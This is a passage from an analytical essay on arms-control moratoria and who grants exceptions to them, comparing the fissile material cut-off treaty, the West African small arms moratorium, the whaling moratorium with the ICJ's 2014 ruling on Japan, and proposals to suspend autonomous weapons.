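In December 1993 the General Assembly called by consensus for a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear explosives. The task of negotiating it went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a body of 65 states in which any member can block a decision. The conference asked a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find terms that everyone could accept. *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) repeated the Assembly's wording as the negotiating mandate and recorded that delegations disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it allowed them to discuss only future production, while others thought it also included past production. A third group also wanted to discuss how states manage their material.

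Shannon got the conference to agree on a mandate in 1995 by leaving this question to be settled later. The delegations accepted that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising for consideration" any of these issues. States that wanted reductions could therefore bring up existing stocks, but nobody had promised that the treaty would cover them.

The name people use for the treaty often reflects their view of its scope. According to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, a summary by an American non-proliferation group, governments that want only a production ban often say "fissile material cut-off treaty", while those that want to include stocks tend to drop "cut-off". Mian and von Hippel write "FM(C)T". Podvig (2024), in *Taking stock of the fissile material cut-off treaty process*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, uses the longer name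 but says in a footnote that he does not mean to settle the scope.

### Who has stopped, and what they have

The United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons. Britain dates its moratorium to 1995. Russia ran its last plutonium-production reactor until 2010, but it agreed with the United States in 1997 not to use the later output in weapons.

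China apparently stopped producing fissile material for weapons around 1990 and told other governments so informally, but it has never declared a moratorium. The United States stressed the lack of a declaration at the Conference on Disarmament, according to *Strat View 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the Pakistani institute CISS. Mian and von Hippel explain that China wants to be able to resume production because American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons might one day threaten its nuclear forces.

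China's civil programme has added to the suspicion. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, records in *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) that, as of March 2026, China had filed no report on its civilian plutonium for any year after 2016. Zhang (2026) reports that China probably began trial operation of its second large breeder reactor in the autumn of 2026, and breeder reactors can make weapon-grade plutonium. However, Russia supplies fuel for these reactors on condition that China does not use it, or anything made with it, for military purposes. China is also building several enrichment plants, but Zhang calculates that their capacity fits its plans for nuclear power. None of this shows that China has gone back to making weapon material, and it would be much easier to tell whether it has if it resumed its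 annual reports.

The table gives SIPRI's estimates, in tonnes, for the beginning of 2025.

| State | Highly enriched uranium in or available for weapons | Plutonium in or available for weapons | Other separated plutonium | Production for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 | 106 | Stopped, with a moratorium |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 | 49.4 | Stopped, with a moratorium |
| France | 25 | 6 | 99 | Stopped, with a moratorium |
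| Britain | 22 | 3.2 | 117 | Stopped, with a moratorium |
| China | 14 | 2.9 | 0.04 (declared in 2016) | Apparently stopped, no moratorium |
| Pakistan | 5.5 | 0.62 | None | Continuing |
| India | None (about 6 tonnes for submarines) | 0.73 | About 11 | Continuing |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.87 | None | Probably continuing |
| North Korea | Uncertain | 0.04 | None | Probably continuing |

According to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*, only the American and British figures for weapon material are based on official data. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44 tonnes of plutonium from its power reactors.

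At 4 kilograms per warhead, Russia has enough weapon plutonium for 22,000 warheads, about four times as many as it has. France has enough for 1,500 and a stockpile of 290. China has enough for about 725, and SIPRI estimates that it already has 620. India has enough for about 180, slightly fewer than the 190 SIPRI estimates it has, so these figures are rough. Even so, a production ban would constrain China and India much sooner than Russia or France.

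A state that has stopped producing fissile material can still build more warheads from its existing stocks. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads and no longer publish the total. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) adds that France will use material from the weapons it retired in the 1990s if it needs to. This would require no new production, so it would not break France's moratorium.

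### Does a cut-off freeze an unfair balance?

The five recognised nuclear powers have agreed to support only a ban on future production. They argue that including stocks would make the treaty impossible to negotiate. Podvig lists further arguments for their position: a production ban would limit the growth of arsenals, bring inspectors to plants in countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and make later disarmament easier. The five particularly want to stop the build-up in India and Pakistan, which is a reasonable aim because both countries are still adding to their stocks and a production ban would end that.

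Pakistan objects that it would give up much more than the states that have already finished producing fissile material for weapons. In June 2014 its ambassador, Zamir Akram, told the conference that a cut-off would "freeze the discriminatory status quo" and leave Pakistan at a permanent disadvantage, according to IPFM. He cited India's larger stock and the main nuclear exporters' decision to lift trade restrictions on India but not on Pakistan. Imported fuel for power stations lets India save its own uranium for weapons if it chooses. In 2025 Pakistan told a General Assembly committee that the treaty's main advocates were the few states for whom it would be "cost-free".

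The argument applies to any freeze, because the agreement entitles the leading state to keep, for as long as it lasts, a lead that a rival might have overcome. NATO made this complaint about Soviet missiles in 1982, and the Japanese navy made it about the battleship ratio. But the gap exists before the freeze and may widen without it, so a state that is behind should compare the freeze with the arms race it would otherwise face.

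Pakistan has nearly caught up with India in weapon plutonium while blocking the talks. IPFM estimated in 2014 that India had 0.57 tonnes and Pakistan 0.17. The latest figures are 0.73 and 0.62. Pakistan also has weapon-grade uranium, whereas India seems to be enriching uranium for submarine reactors. At 4 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium per warhead, Pakistan has enough material for about 375 warheads, twice the figure for India. The estimates are uncertain, but a freeze today that counted only weapon material would probably leave Pakistan ahead.

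The charge of inequality now depends largely on India's civilian plutonium, which has grown from an estimated 5 tonnes in 2014 to about 11 tonnes. Most of it is outside international inspection. India could in theory put it directly into weapons, though Podvig thinks this is unlikely. India could also use it to fuel a breeder reactor that makes weapon-grade plutonium. Negotiators could address this serious concern by placing that stock under inspection, without first settling what happens to Russia's 672 tonnes of uranium.

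India says it is willing to negotiate a treaty in Geneva under the Shannon mandate, provided that the treaty is verifiable and treats all states equally. It wants the treaty to cover only future production. In 2005 it promised the United States that it would work towards such a treaty, but it has not declared a moratorium of its own. As long as Pakistan blocks the talks, India does not have to show whether it would stop production. In 2023, India, Pakistan, China and Russia voted against a General Assembly paragraph asking states with weapon material to be more open about it.

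Many states without nuclear weapons want reductions for a different reason. They gave up the option of building weapons under the NPT in return for a vague promise of disarmament, and they fear that a cut-off would leave them with no influence over existing stocks. South Africa told the conference in 2014 that it was sceptical of a simple cut-off, according to *Japan assumes the CD presidency*, a report by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. A United Nations transcript shows that Cuba abstained on a resolution about the treaty in 2025 because it considered a production ban alone insufficient.

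### Declarations, inspections and phased cuts

States could begin by declaring how much material they have, as the United States and Britain have done. A declaration does not reduce stocks, but without one nobody could tell how much material a later cut of 20 per cent would remove. Inspectors could not check the material inside warheads, because governments keep the designs secret. Podvig describes a way around this, called deferred verification, in which a state declares its total and inspectors check all but the sensitive part. They measure that part only when it leaves the weapon programme, so a false declaration might go undetected for many years.

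Alternatively, states could declare which material they no longer need for weapons and put it under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, with inspections to ensure that it does not return to military use. Around 2014, Mian and von Hippel calculated that the recognised nuclear powers could release more than 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 250 tonnes of plutonium, with the United States and Russia each keeping enough for 5,000 warheads. Russia had already diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold it to the United States as power station fuel.

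This approach is weak because each government decides for itself what counts as excess and may change its mind. In 2010 the United States and Russia agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon plutonium each. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and left it in October 2025. The United States cancelled its own disposal programme in May 2025 and is now negotiating with five companies that may use nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium in reactors. Diluting weapon uranium into power-station fuel has proved more durable than promises, because reversing it requires enriching the uranium again.

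In 2014, Pakistan proposed a much wider version that would exempt only the material in deployed warheads and stored warhead components. Inspectors would monitor all other material, including India's civilian plutonium, naval fuel and retired warheads. Since other nuclear states would probably refuse to give up their working reserves, Pakistan also suggested shrinking those reserves through "mutual and balanced reductions".

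A treaty could instead schedule cuts in phases, say 10 per cent of each stock every five years. Podvig doubts that negotiators could agree on a formula, because it would depend on secret facts such as how much material each warhead contains. He suggests that the treaty provide the inspectors and procedures for eliminating material and leave the amounts to separate disarmament agreements. This is probably the most practical of the middle options because governments could start without an agreed formula, but it gives Pakistan no assurance that India's stock will ever shrink.

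### Two states with material for 100 and 40 warheads

Suppose there are two invented countries, Arvenia and Belmark. Arvenia has enough fissile material for 100 warheads, but has assembled only 45 and keeps the rest of the material in reserve. Belmark has enough for 40 warheads and has assembled all of them. The table shows what each country would have left for weapons under different rules if production stops.

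| Rule | Arvenia | Belmark | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 40 | 2.5 to 1 | 60 |
| Each gives up half | 50 | 20 | 2.5 to 1 | 30 |
| Each gives up material for 20 | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 | 60 |
| Common ceiling of 70 | 70 | 40 | 1.75 to 1 | 30 |
| Common ceiling of 40 | 40 | 40 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Safeguards on all material outside warheads | 45 | 40 | 1.1 to 1 | 5 |

Arvenia would happily accept the freeze, because it could still more than double its arsenal from its reserve. Belmark's answer should depend on what would happen without the freeze. If Belmark can make material for four warheads a year and Arvenia has stopped production for good, Belmark would catch up in 15 years, and the freeze would prevent that. If Arvenia could restart and make material for ten a year, the gap would grow by six a year, and Belmark would do better to accept.

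Halving both stocks would weaken Belmark more than Arvenia, even though it sounds fair. Arvenia could point out that the difference would also halve, and Belmark could reply that the ratio would stay the same. Arvenia would give up only reserve material and keep all 45 of its warheads, while Belmark would have to dismantle 20. If Belmark expects a surprise attack to destroy half its force, it can count on 20 surviving warheads now but only ten after the cut, so it would probably refuse. It has even more reason to refuse an equal cut of 20 each, which would leave the difference at 60 and raise the ratio to four to one.

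A common ceiling of 40 would require Belmark to give up only future production. Arvenia would lose most of its material and five finished warheads, so it would want something in return, perhaps limits on Belmark's army. A ceiling of 70 would be easier for both governments to accept. Arvenia would give up some of its reserve but stay ahead, and Belmark would see both the ratio and the difference shrink without losing a warhead. This ceiling would produce equality only if Belmark were free to build up to 70, which would require production to continue.

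The last rule resembles Pakistan's proposal and comes close to parity. IPFM noted in 2014 that India and Pakistan had similar numbers of warheads, so a plan that exempted only warheads would in effect make them equal. Arvenia could defeat the rule by turning its reserve into 55 more warheads before the treaty took effect. Negotiators would therefore need a past cut-off date and a way to establish how many warheads each side had then.

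### Submarine fuel, civil plutonium and tritium

Most negotiators expect the treaty to let states make enriched uranium to fuel ships and submarines. British and American naval reactors run on weapon-grade uranium, and the United States has about 85 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in reserve for its fleet, which is enough for almost 3,400 warheads at 25 kilograms each.

Both countries now plan to produce more. The United States has ordered a pilot plant. In June 2026 Britain, which stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1962, asked the enrichment company Urenco to help it produce submarine fuel, according to IPFM's *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The Dutch government, which owns a third of Urenco, told its parliament that the company is obliged to cooperate. In UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), British ministers maintained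 that the plan would be fully consistent with their moratorium. The plan does comply with the moratorium's wording, which covers only production for weapons. But a warhead could use the same uranium, so other states will want proof that none of it is diverted to weapons. Submarines also may not need weapon-grade fuel, since French ones run on low-enriched uranium.

A government could cheat by ordering more fuel than its submarines need, or by holding back some of the uranium during manufacture. Inspectors could weigh the uranium entering the factory, but navies keep their fuel designs secret and would not let them examine the finished fuel. Mian and von Hippel suggest measuring the fuel with neutrons through a closed container. Inspectors would then watch the crew load it, and the reactor compartment would stay sealed until the next refuelling. Nobody has yet shown that a major navy would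 allow this.

Plutonium is hard to measure accurately enough at civil reprocessing plants. Mian and von Hippel give the example of Japan's Rokkasho plant, which would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. An error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, enough for 20 modern warheads. Japan built Rokkasho with inspection in mind, but at older plants in the nuclear-armed states, high radiation prevents inspectors from installing their own instruments in some areas. Inspectors may also have to rely on estimates of how much plutonium the incoming fuel contains. These estimates can be wrong by about 5 per cent, or 400 kilograms a year at a plant of Rokkasho's size.

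Civil enrichment plants are easier to check from inside, where inspectors wipe surfaces and look for particles of highly enriched uranium. In a plant that once made weapon material, inspectors will find old particles and must date them to tell whether anyone has cheated recently. A small secret centrifuge plant is hard to find because it looks like light industry from outside and uses about as much electricity.

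Tritium, the form of hydrogen used in boosted warheads, is not fissile, so a treaty limited to fissile material would not restrict it. It decays by more than 5 per cent a year, so nuclear-armed states must keep making it in reactors, which can also make plutonium. SIPRI estimates that Israel has about 870 kilograms of weapon plutonium, assuming that its Dimona reactor has been used partly for tritium since 1997. Without that assumption, the figure could be as high as 1,150 kilograms. The difference is enough for 70 warheads, and outsiders cannot tell which figure is right. Banning tritium as well would remove this justification for running the reactors, but boosted warheads would gradually stop working properly, and their owners would regard that as forced disarmament.

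Imports are another gap, because a state could stop production and draw on an ally's stock unless the treaty also restricts transfers. Podvig notes that a 1958 agreement allows the United States to send Britain nuclear material for several military purposes, apparently including weapons.

### The talks in 2026

The Conference on Disarmament has still not started negotiating the treaty. In 2025 Pakistan declared that the Shannon mandate had "outlived its utility". Pakistan took over the conference's rotating presidency in August 2026 (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament*, 2026), but the post gives it little extra power. It can block the talks because the conference decides by consensus, and every other member can block them for the same reason.

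Japan launched a group of treaty supporters called the FMCT Friends in 2024, and ministers from the group met in September 2025. Japan, Britain, the European Union and others also submitted a paper urging progress to a preparatory session for the NPT's five-yearly review conference. The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, the main disagreement was about Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli war against Iran, so the fissile material dispute did not cause the failure.

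Supporters could leave Geneva and negotiate among themselves, as the states that banned landmines did in the 1990s. No single government could then stop them. But if China, India and Pakistan stayed away, a production ban would mostly bind countries that have already stopped producing or never started.

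## Who grants exceptions: the West African small arms moratorium and the whaling moratorium

Even a strict ban on producing fissile material would probably let navies make submarine fuel, and each navy would judge for itself how much it needed. Moratoria on small arms and whaling show why it matters who grants exceptions. From the late 1990s, West African governments that wanted to import rifles had to ask their neighbours first. The moratorium on commercial whaling let each government issue its own permits to kill whales for research. Although it is not an arms measure, it is relevant because an international court has ruled on whether one state misused those permits.

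### A three-year halt to importing, exporting and making guns

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) declared its moratorium in Abuja on 31 October 1998. The idea came from Alpha Oumar Konaré, the president of Mali, after his government had made peace with rebels in the north. All 16 member states signed, according to *West Africa Small Arms Moratorium* (2023) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

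ECOWAS's *Declaration of a Moratorium on Importation, Exportation and Manufacture of Light Weapons* (1998) stops the three activities in its title for a renewable period of three years and contains no exceptions. In December 1999, 13 months into the moratorium, the same governments signed a Code of Conduct that added ammunition and components and set out the first written procedure for requesting an exemption.

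Neither text required governments to give up the weapons they already had. *Small Arms Control in West Africa* (Ebo and Mazal, 2003), an assessment for the peacebuilding group International Alert, put the number of small arms in the region at about 7 million, with some 77,000 of them held by the main rebel groups. Under the Code, states were to collect and destroy illegal weapons and any surplus to their security needs, but each state decided what was surplus.

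A three-year term made the declaration easier to sign and meant that the moratorium would lapse unless governments renewed it. They did so in July 2001, for another three years. Ebo and Mazal think the spread of small arms may have worsened during the first term, so the renewal does not show that the moratorium was working.

### Asking the neighbours

A government could apply for an exemption from the West African moratorium to meet "legitimate national security needs" or the requirements of international peace operations. The ECOWAS secretariat assessed the request and sent it to all the other members. If no member objected within 30 days, the secretariat could issue a certificate. If one did, the case went to the Mediation and Security Council, a body of nine member governments. A buyer with a certificate had to attach it to its application for an export licence in the country selling the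 weapons.

Unusually, armies and police forces had no standing exemption. A government had to tell its neighbours what it was buying, including those it might soon be at war with. However, the Code did not define a legitimate security need, so almost any government facing a rebellion could claim one. Private citizens could own a single weapon for hunting or sport, if their national commission on small arms recommended it and the secretariat agreed.

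Peacekeepers had to declare all their light weapons and ammunition to the secretariat at the start of an operation, so that ECOWAS could check that they took everything home afterwards. Francis Keili, a Sierra Leonean security official, writes in UNIDIR's *The complex dynamics of small arms in West Africa* (2009) that poorly paid soldiers often came back from Liberia and Sierra Leone with their weapons and sold them. The United Nations, however, had not signed the moratorium, and officials of its mission in Sierra Leone said they first had to settle political and legal questions with UN headquarters. In October 2003 the register of peacekeepers' weapons still did not exist, and nobody had decided who would authorise, fund or run it.

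### Forty-seven exemptions and 200 tons of weapons

Between January 2001 and early November 2002, ECOWAS granted 47 exemptions. Côte d'Ivoire received 19, Nigeria and Sierra Leone seven each, Benin five, Ghana four, Senegal three, and Gambia and Niger one each. The number rose from 12 in 2001 to 35 in 2002, mostly because of Côte d'Ivoire, where fighting between rival troops broke out in September 2002. The list records no quantities, so an exemption for 50 police pistols would count the same as one for a shipload of rifles. It also records no refusals, so an outsider cannot tell whether any member ever objected.

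Ebo and Mazal take the applications as proof of some compliance. That seems right, because a government that meant to ignore the moratorium would have had little reason to ask permission. But for the same reason, the list mainly covers the more honest buyers. Burkina Faso and Liberia, which according to UN reports had helped to arm rebels in Sierra Leone, are not on it. A task force from the UN programme supporting the moratorium visited Burkina Faso in March 2000 and reported a "flagrant violation".

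The best-documented breach involved Liberia. UN News' *UN panel reports violations of embargo against Liberia* (2002) describes six cargo aircraft that delivered about 200 tons of weapons and ammunition. The export documents falsely named Nigeria as the destination, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Says Liberia Illegally Importing Arms*. The Yugoslav seller said it believed it had valid contracts with Nigeria's defence ministry. Even a genuine Nigerian order would have needed an ECOWAS exemption, so a licensing official in Belgrade could have stopped the sale by checking the certificate with the secretariat in Abuja.

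The waiver procedure therefore depended on officials in countries outside the moratorium. The main Western exporters had promised support through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their arms export controls, but Yugoslavia did not belong to it.

ECOWAS could do little to catch offenders itself. It could not build the planned regional arms register because most members had no national register. Ebo and Mazal describe the office overseeing the moratorium as "skeletal". They recommended making the moratorium legally binding, which would have allowed penalties, but Liberia was already under a binding UN arms embargo when the six aircraft landed.

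Another weakness of the halt on manufacture was illegal gunmaking. In one of Ghana's ten regions, about 2,500 blacksmiths had the skill to make one or two guns a week each, although many lacked the equipment. Keili cites an estimate of 75,000 illegal craft guns in Ghana, and quotes a campaigner for the UN's development programme who thought these guns were filling the gap left by limits on the international trade. Blacksmiths who made guns were already breaking Ghanaian law, so a waiver procedure was irrelevant to them.

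### How the 2006 convention rewrote the exemptions

On 14 June 2006, ECOWAS governments adopted a permanent convention to replace the moratorium. The moratorium was to stay in force until nine states had ratified the convention (Modern Ghana, *ECOWAS states failed to ratify small arms convention*). The convention took effect on 29 September 2009 (ECOWAS, 2024).

The convention keeps almost the same two grounds for an exemption as the Code of Conduct but changes nearly everything else about the procedure. The table compares the two texts as published by ECOWAS.

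| | Code of Conduct, 1999 | Convention, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| What the request must contain | Not specified | Quantity, type, serial numbers, every company and broker, route, storage, end user and purpose |
| First assessment | By the secretariat, using criteria still to be written | By the Executive Secretary, in a reasoned opinion |
| Decision | Approved if no member objects | Consensus of the members |
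| If members disagree | Mediation and Security Council | Mediation and Security Council |
| Grounds for refusal | None listed | Arms embargoes, likely abuses, regional instability, corruption, risk of diversion and others |
| Publication | Only a report to heads of state on arms orders and stocks | Yearly public report on exemptions and refusals |
| Manufacture | Halted | Regulated |
| Penalties | None | Sanctions, if the ECOWAS court finds a breach |

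The convention's list of grounds for refusal is the main improvement. Members may not approve a shipment that breaks an embargo, even for an ally, and a state that wants to block a rival's purchase has to supply evidence. But some of the grounds are very broad. The convention rules out any transfer that would prolong an armed conflict, which could cover most weapons a government wants for fighting rebels, so members still have to judge what counts as legitimate defence.

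The convention is weaker than the moratorium in two respects. First, it requires states only to control the manufacture of guns, probably because a complete halt had never been realistic. Second, its ban on transfers to non-state groups exempts those that the importing government explicitly authorises. This rules out arming rebels in a neighbouring country but allows a government to arm its own militias, as the governments of Côte d'Ivoire, Liberia and Sierra Leone had done.

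Compliance with the convention has varied between countries, according to Banini (2023). UNIDIR's *Weapons and Ammunition Management Country Insight* (2020) found that in April 2018 not all of Liberia's security forces understood how to apply for an exemption. ECOWAS was still teaching the procedure in August 2026, when it ran a three-day course in Accra where Ghanaian officials practised on simulated applications (ECOWAS 2026). A similar course in Gambia covered the standard forms for making requests and reporting deliveries. The delivery form is useful because a certificate shows only what a government said it would buy. Mali, where the idea began, left ECOWAS in January 2025 with Burkina Faso and Niger.

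### Zero catch limits and the states that opted out

The whaling convention of 1946 created the International Whaling Commission, whose members write the detailed rules in an annex called the Schedule. In July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero for all stocks, starting with the 1985–86 season. It also committed to assessing the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to considering other limits.

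Scientists did much of that work, devising a cautious formula for calculating safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994. But its members could not agree on the accompanying inspection rules, so the zero limits remained. The 1982 text had only required the commission to consider new limits, and changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes. The whaling moratorium therefore continues unless members agree to change it, whereas the West African moratorium would have ended in 2001 if governments had not acted.

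A state that objects to an amendment in time is not bound by it unless it later withdraws the objection. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the zero catch limits, though Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections. Norway kept its objection. It paused commercial whaling after 1987 and resumed in 1993 under quotas it sets itself, which breaks no rule and requires no permit from the commission. The right to object helps explain why states accepted majority voting, but the states with the most whalers had the strongest reason to use it.

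Iceland did not object in 1982, so the moratorium bound it. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and later applied to return with a reservation rejecting the zero catch limits. The commission refused twice, then readmitted it by one vote in October 2002. Iceland had promised not to hunt commercially before 2006, and resumed in October of that year. By leaving and returning, it obtained the exemption it had failed to claim in 1982. A treaty can prevent this by prohibiting reservations, though a state in Iceland's position might then stay outside.

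The commission itself sets the catch limits for subsistence hunting by indigenous and other traditional communities, usually for several years at a time. These limits cover hunts in Greenland, Alaska, the Russian far east and the Caribbean island of Bequia. This part of the whaling system is the closest to the West African one, and other parties can misuse their power to refuse. In May 2002 Japan and its allies blocked the quota for Alaskan and Russian hunters during an argument about Japan's own coastal whaling. The commission approved it five months later. In 2012 a majority rejected Denmark's request on behalf of Greenland, partly because restaurants there sold whale meat to tourists. Greenland then set its own quotas until the commission approved new ones in 2014.

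### Research permits in the Antarctic

Article VIII of the whaling convention lets any government give its nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions it "thinks fit". A 1937 agreement contained a similar clause. While commercial whaling was allowed, people who wanted to sell whale meat had little reason to abuse a research permit. The commission removed that safeguard in 1982, when it set commercial catch limits to zero but left Article VIII unchanged.

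Japan withdrew its objection because the United States was threatening its access to fishing grounds. In the 1987–88 season it began JARPA, an Antarctic research programme under which it killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Its stated aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, track changes in stocks and improve the management of minke whales.

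| Species | Planned catch per year | Period for useful results | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, give or take 10 per cent | 6 years | About 3,600 in eight seasons, falling from 853 to 103 a year |
| Fin | 50 | 12 years | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | 12 years | None |

The convention requires permit holders to process the whales they kill as far as practicable, and Japan sold the meat to help pay for the research. Before issuing permits, a government must send its plans to the commission's Scientific Committee, which can comment on them but cannot block the permits.

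### The test in Australia v. Japan

Australia took Japan to court in May 2010, and New Zealand intervened. Australia argued that JARPA II was not for purposes of scientific research and therefore broke the zero catch limits, the rules of the Southern Ocean whale sanctuary, and a ban on most whaling from factory ships.

The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) records that Japan first claimed research whaling lay entirely outside the convention. Japan later accepted that Article VIII was an exemption within the convention but maintained that the government issuing a permit was best placed to judge the research. In its view, the judges could intervene only if that government's decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan made a large concession by agreeing with its opponents that the decision had to be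 objectively reasonable.

The Court held that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but that whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The judges asked whether the programme involved scientific research and whether, in its use of lethal methods, its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision. They said the intentions of individual officials were irrelevant, so Australia did not have to prove that anyone had lied.

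The Court did not accept all of Australia's arguments. It rejected Australia's four-part definition of scientific research, under which scientists could kill whales only if no other method would achieve their aims. Australia had based the definition partly on resolutions of the whaling commission, but the Court pointed out that Japan had not supported many of them. Under those that all members had supported, states only had to consider non-lethal methods.

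The judges accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research and that its researchers could not obtain some of their data from living whales. The programme's weakness was its catch targets. The annual minke target was about twice that of the first programme, although the two programmes had similar aims. Japan had adopted the new target before the Scientific Committee finished its final review of the first programme. The plan did not clearly explain how Japan had chosen the sample size for each research question. Japan also produced no study of whether non-lethal methods could have replaced some of the killing.

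Even the full sample of fin and humpback whales would have been too small to give statistically useful results on at least one central question. Japan also did not explain how it could study competition between species when it planned to finish its research on minkes in six years and on the other two species in 12. By 2014 it had caught very few fin whales and no humpbacks, yet it had not revised the plan.

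Japan blamed the low catches partly on sabotage by anti-whaling activists and argued that it could still get useful results from fewer whales. That argument damaged its case, because either a few hundred minke whales a year were enough and the target of 850 was too high, or 850 were necessary and the programme was failing. For scientific output, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine minke whales and did not address the programme's aims.

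On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had broken all three rules. It ordered Japan to revoke any existing permits for JARPA II and to issue no more under that programme. It found by thirteen votes to three that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan for scientific review.

Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf dissented from the main findings. Owada argued that the reasonableness test had no basis in the convention and made judges consider scientific questions that belonged to the Scientific Committee. He would have asked only whether Japan had acted in good faith. His objection is somewhat weaker because Japan had accepted a test of objective reasonableness and because the committee has no power to reject a permit.

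Bennouna and Yusuf argued more convincingly that the zero limits apply to whaling "for commercial purposes", and that a badly designed research programme is not necessarily commercial. The majority avoided this question by treating all whaling outside Article VIII, except subsistence hunting, as subject to the zero limits. That reading is a little hard to reconcile with the wording, but the alternative would have left whaling under an invalid research permit with no catch limit.

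### What Japan did next

Japan said it would obey the judgment and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. But the order covered only JARPA II, and Japan soon proposed a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. The whaling commission's expert panel concluded in 2015 that Japan had not shown a need to kill the whales. Japan started the programme anyway that December and caught 333 whales a season for four seasons.

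In October 2015 Japan also changed the declaration by which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, excluding disputes over living resources of the sea, so Australia could no longer bring the same kind of case against the new programme. The judgment did have an effect, as Japan cut its Antarctic target by more than half, but Japan's lawyers also learned from it much of what a second plan needed to contain.

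In September 2018 the whaling commission rejected a Japanese proposal to reopen commercial whaling, by 41 votes to 27. Japan announced in December that it would leave, and on 1 July 2019 it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic. That achieved Australia's practical aim, but the commission could no longer set limits for one of the main whaling countries. A stricter research clause from the start might have saved more whales, but it might also have led Japan to leave much earlier.

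### Who decides, by what test and for how long

| Exception | Who decides | Test | Reporting | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West African exemption under the 2006 convention | The other members, or a council of governments | Legitimate security need or peace operation, with listed grounds for refusal | Before approval and after delivery | The period stated in the request |
| Subsistence whaling | Three-quarters of the votes in the commission | The needs of the community and the state of the stock | Catches, to the commission | Several years |
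| Norway's objection | Norway | None | Catches, to the commission | Until Norway withdraws it |
| Research whaling | The state issuing the permit | "For purposes of scientific research" | Plans to scientists beforehand, then permits and results | Whatever the state chooses |

Letting other parties decide on exemptions makes concealment harder but does not ensure strictness. West African governments that expect to need exemptions themselves have a reason to be lenient with one another, while the whaling commission sometimes refused requests for reasons unrelated to the hunt. An independent panel could decide instead, provided that its refusals were binding. The whaling commission's Scientific Committee had the expertise to do this but could not issue binding refusals.

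If states keep the power to grant their own exceptions, the moratorium text can at least require them to answer in advance the questions the Court asked in 2014. A state would have to give its aims, justify the scale of the activity, show that it had considered less harmful methods and set an end date. The American officials who approved small nuclear safety experiments in 1959 could have answered most of these questions, but only by making the programme public. Drafters could require similar answers before a state permits a large AI training run.

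Reporting is worth requiring even when those who receive the reports cannot stop the activity. Japan had to file a detailed plan for JARPA II, and Australia won its case largely by comparing that plan with what the whalers did. But reporting did not prevent the whalers from killing about 3,600 whales before the ruling.

The Court counted JARPA II's lack of a planned end against it. If the programme's permit had expired after three years, Japan would have had to defend the results in 2008, five years before the hearings in The Hague.

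## The proposed moratorium on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have not agreed on how to define them, whereas the dispute over Japan's whaling was about its purpose. A change of software can turn an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one. A UN expert proposed a moratorium on these weapons in 2013, when few were in service. No major military power declared one, and in November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to work out rules.

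### What Heyns asked states to suspend

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked the Human Rights Council to call on all states to declare national moratoria on "lethal autonomous robotics". The moratoria would cover "at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of such weapons, and would last until states had agreed on an international framework. States debated the proposal on 30 May 2013. According to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, this was their first discussion of fully autonomous weapons in an international forum.

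The list does not include research or development, although Article 36 summarised the proposal as a moratorium on development. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quoted a version of the list without "testing", which would have allowed an army to continue live-fire trials of a prototype.

Heyns counted research and development among the activities that arms control agreements typically restrict, but he wrote that the importance of free scientific study was a "powerful disincentive" to regulating them. Regulation is also difficult because robots improve in small steps, and military and civilian machines share much of their technology. Still, he warned that "technology creep" could produce a dangerous situation almost unnoticed, and he wanted states to regulate the technology where necessary as it developed. The words "at least" would have let a government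 add research to its own moratorium.

Engineers could therefore have continued up to the first trial. This would limit software less than a nuclear device, because engineers can test much of a program in a simulator. Heyns did not say whether simulation counted as testing, and each state would have decided for itself, since he proposed national moratoria and no inspectors. He asked governments only to be more open about how they review new weapons.

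### Three systems under one definition

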